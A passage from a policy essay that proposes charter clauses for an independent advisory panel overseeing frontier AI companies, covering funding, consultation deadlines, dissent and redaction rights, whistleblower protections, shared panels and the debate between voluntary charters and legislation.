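The 4% rule also assumes that the investments earn 4% on top of inflation. Low-risk government securities, which Meta's trust agreement normally requires, probably wouldn't earn that much. A broad stock market fund might, but AI companies and their suppliers make up a good part of the market, so the panel's income would rise with the share prices of the companies it was supposed to criticise. The trustees would have to exclude those shares and accept a less diversified fund.

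A rolling reserve is cheaper.

> 5\. The company keeps enough money in an irrevocable trust to cover six years of the panel's costs and tops it up every year. The host institution sets members' fees, pays every member the same and raises the fees with inflation.

Six years of funding comes to $12 million for the $2 million panel and $180 million for a $30 million board. If the company stopped paying, the panel could still run for six years, long enough for its newest member to finish a term. An endowment protects a panel better because the panel never has to ask for more money. But a company is more likely to agree to $12 million than to a $50 million endowment, and six years' notice of a funding cut is much more than Meta's board received.

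### Hearing the advice in time

The Oversight Board can spend most of a year on one case. A panel that worked at that speed would be advising on models the company had already replaced.

> 6\. The company sends the panel a written proposal and its test results at least 21 days before a decision within the panel's remit. It answers the panel's advice in writing, with reasons, before it acts.

| Day | Step |
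|---|---|
| 0 | The company sends its proposal and test results |
| 10 | The panel gives its advice |
| 15 | The company answers; a member who still disagrees sends it a draft dissent |
| 20 | The member may publish everything the company has not challenged |
| 21 | The company may go ahead |
| 25 | A reviewer rules on the challenged passages |

The company should publish the advice and its response to it on the day it announces the decision, with the same redactions as a dissent. In an emergency, such as when a model already causing harm needs a fix, the company could act immediately and consult the panel within three days. It would have to explain publicly why it couldn't wait, since otherwise it could call any release an emergency.

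A company usually spends more than twenty-one days training and testing a major model, so most of the consultation could happen during that work. This overlap matters because a twenty-one-day delay would put a company at a disadvantage in a race with others.

Three weeks isn't enough for nine part-time advisors to test a model themselves. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. The panel could pick the two or three claims a release most depends on and ask evaluators already inside the company to check them.

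*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to frontier companies from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets a good standard for what panel members may see. It asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff and the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, excluding the sensitive data of customers and other outsiders. The company could keep its most sensitive files in a secure reading room. It should also promise in writing not to punish employees for answering the panel's questions, because frightened employees will tell the panel little. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had left former colleagues at OpenAI afraid to speak.

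### The dissent clause

> 7\. Any member may publish a disagreement with the company and the reasons for it. The member first sends the company a draft. Within five days, the company may mark passages that would reveal a trade secret or someone's private data, or would help a person attack a system or cause serious physical harm, giving a reason for each. After five days, the member may publish everything unmarked. A reviewer appointed by the host institution rules on the marked passages within five more days. If the reviewer misses that deadline, the marks lapse after another five days, except where publication could endanger someone. Each redaction expires after six months unless the reviewer renews it. The company may never redact the fact that a member disagreed.

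The grounds in (b) resemble those in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which allows redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. The letter does not allow redactions to prevent embarrassment or a fall in the share price. If the company hasn't announced that a model exists, the member could write under part (f) only that they had objected to "a decision about an unreleased model", and add the details when the redaction expired.

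The reviewer should be someone who understands security and has no stake in the dispute, perhaps a former judge or official with a technical assistant. No reviewer could authorise publishing information that the government had classified. A company might request redactions to half the draft to wear the member down, so the reviewer should publish how many requests they rejected.

The clause would spare members the choice that Axon's advisors faced between resigning and keeping quiet. It wouldn't end arguments about whether they should stay. After Meta changed its moderation rules in January 2025, a coalition of more than 250 advocates, researchers and fact-checkers told all the Oversight Board's members to resign, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The board stayed and could criticise the changes publicly, as it did, because it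 controls what it publishes. An advisor without the right to publish would have had a much weaker reason to stay.

### Closing the panel

> 8\. The company may close the panel only on two years' notice. The panel keeps its access and funding during that time and publishes a final report.

A large fine for breaking any of these promises might not hold up in court. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far larger than the likely loss, and it is hard to say what a university loses when a company fails to consult its panel. Money already in the trust is safer because nobody has to sue for it. The host could also ask a court to order the company to hand over a proposal or some documents, though a judge might not act within 21 days.

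A hostile management could still ignore the panel's advice without breaking any clause, but each time it would have to publish its reasons and name the people who gave them.

### Whether whistleblower law covers advisors

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, would not usually protect a member of this panel. It bars developers from punishing or contractually silencing employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but an outside advisor is not normally an employee. SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have defined employees to include unpaid advisors who worked on such risks.

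Even for employees, SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not statements to the press. The report must also concern a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It wouldn't protect an advisor who spoke up because they thought a chatbot was making teenagers dependent on it.

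Two other laws go further in some respects. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. The EU's whistleblower directive covers self-employed people and volunteers, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. But most disagreements between advisors and companies are about whether a lawful decision is wise, which none of these laws covers.

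The charter therefore has to supply the protection. It should let members take any concern to the attorney general at any time without going through the redaction procedure, and it should stop the company from suing over anything that has been through that procedure. The main precedent is "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which current and former staff of AI companies published in 2024. It was written for employees, but advisors need the same two protections. Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* reports that the staff asked companies not to enforce agreements against risk-related criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

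### A body that several companies share

If five companies each set up a panel of nine, they would need 45 advisors. One shared body of 15 could do much of the same work, and could notice when one company's safety claims were weaker than its rivals'. It would also be harder for any one company to shut down by withdrawing its funding. If the five split a $30 million budget equally, each would pay $6 million. If one left, the other four could cover the full budget by paying $7.5 million each.

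The drawback of a shared body is that its members would learn every company's secrets. *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* suggests that Meta may not want a board that has spent years studying its internal processes to advise its competitors. A shared body could divide its members into teams and show each company's documents only to the team working on them, as the EU's AI panel does. This would protect secrets reasonably well but make it harder to compare companies.

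The other difficulty is keeping companies from leaving. A two-year notice period would cost a departing company $12 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. Brokers in the United States can't leave so easily, because the law generally requires them to belong to a self-regulatory body. The largest, FINRA, writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission and gets most of its funding from their fees.

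*How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar body for AI, which the White House was reportedly reviewing by August 2026. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body. Either body would be more a regulator than an advisor, but its compulsory fees could also pay for an advisory panel. The companies would then have no control over the money, though politicians might, as they have had with American accounting bodies.

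### The Oversight Board's open letter

The most prominent advocates of a body like this have an interest in running it. The Oversight Board published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) on 1 October 2026 as an open letter to AI companies. According to Sina Finance (2026), the letter sets three conditions for any oversight body: it must have a diverse membership, not operate in isolation, and be independent of the companies it oversees.

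These conditions are sensible, and they also suit the Oversight Board. *Working in Partnership*, its page for potential partners, advertises that the board's members have lived in close to 30 countries and speak more than 30 languages. Members had been making their case to the AI industry for some time, from *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) to *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026), published two weeks before the letter. *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that some AI companies have privately signalled that they would be open to working with the board.

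The board would have difficulty with the third condition because Meta, which funds it and appoints its trustees, also develops AI models. If the board reviewed OpenAI or Google, Meta would be paying for a review of its competitor. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators. The board would need new trustees, separate funding and Meta's consent to meet that standard.

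Yoshino and Lemos, two of the board's members, have published a more detailed list of protections. Like the charter above, it includes irrevocable funding, staggered terms, removal only for cause and public replies to advice. They also want members from around the world, published opinions and some decisions that bind the company.

A part-time panel shouldn't make binding decisions. Anyone who can stop a release has to be available at short notice, understand the evidence in depth and take responsibility for the result, and nine people with other jobs can't reliably do that. It would be better to give the panel direct access to a body that already has that power, such as OpenAI's safety committee or the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects.

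Their other suggestion, that overseers need standards the company can't change for its own convenience, is more useful. In a discussion on Lawfare, Yoshino compared the board's work to judicial review, with Meta's content rules serving as the statutes. An AI company's published safety policy could serve the same purpose. The panel could then say that a release broke the company's own rules, which is harder to dismiss than nine people's opinion. Since the company writes the policy, it should have to consult the panel before weakening it, as the charter's remit already requires.

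The Oversight Board's record doesn't settle how much companies would listen. Its members say Meta has adopted 75% of its recommendations in full or in part, but the board's home page lists 60% of more than 250 as "implemented or in progress" (Oversight Board, 2024). The figures may differ partly because they were counted at different times. The charter should require the panel, not the company, to track what happens to each recommendation and publish its status, so that others can do their own count.

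### Would only legislation be enough?

Many people who want stronger oversight think voluntary panels are a distraction. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to US Senate leaders that AI companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for mandatory, independent audits under standards set by the government. Wheeler takes a similar position in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

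The Dispatch adds that private governance mostly acts after harm has occurred, and that it encourages lawmakers to become complacent and lose touch with the technology. The first complaint doesn't apply to a panel that a company must consult 21 days before a release. The second might, because a company with an impressive panel could tell Congress that it already has oversight. The panel's members would have to be willing to contradict the company.

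The coalition is right that the basic weakness of a charter is that it can't bind a company that refuses to sign it. The companies that most need outside advice may be the least willing to accept it. Managers under pressure from investors also have little obvious reason to agree to all eight clauses, though they might after a scandal, as Meta did, or when they need something from a regulator, as OpenAI did in 2025.

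However, a law requiring audits would not replace advisors, because auditors check whether a company has met a standard, while an advisor can say that the standard is wrong or that the product is a bad idea. Yoshino and Lemos call legislation "necessary, but insufficient" because it is slow. They have a stake in the alternative, but their point holds. Government bodies also have trouble staying independent. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a company can promise its advisors more job security than Congress can give many federal regulators.

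The wider debate has not produced an agreed model. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI governance from the second half of 2026. One was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies and another by 84 academics, campaigners and technical experts, mainly from the global majority. All four letters treated independent oversight as essential and three called for shared standards, but few people had signed more than one. An article in Just Security proposes a combination of independent boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic labs and "user councils", each checking companies and governments.

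Existing law could make a voluntary charter harder to abandon. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company wrote its charter into that framework, the attorney general could enforce it. The company could still amend the framework, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The fine is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Congress could override such state laws, though the coalition urged it not to. But the attorney general wouldn't depend on the company for money or access, as the host institution might.
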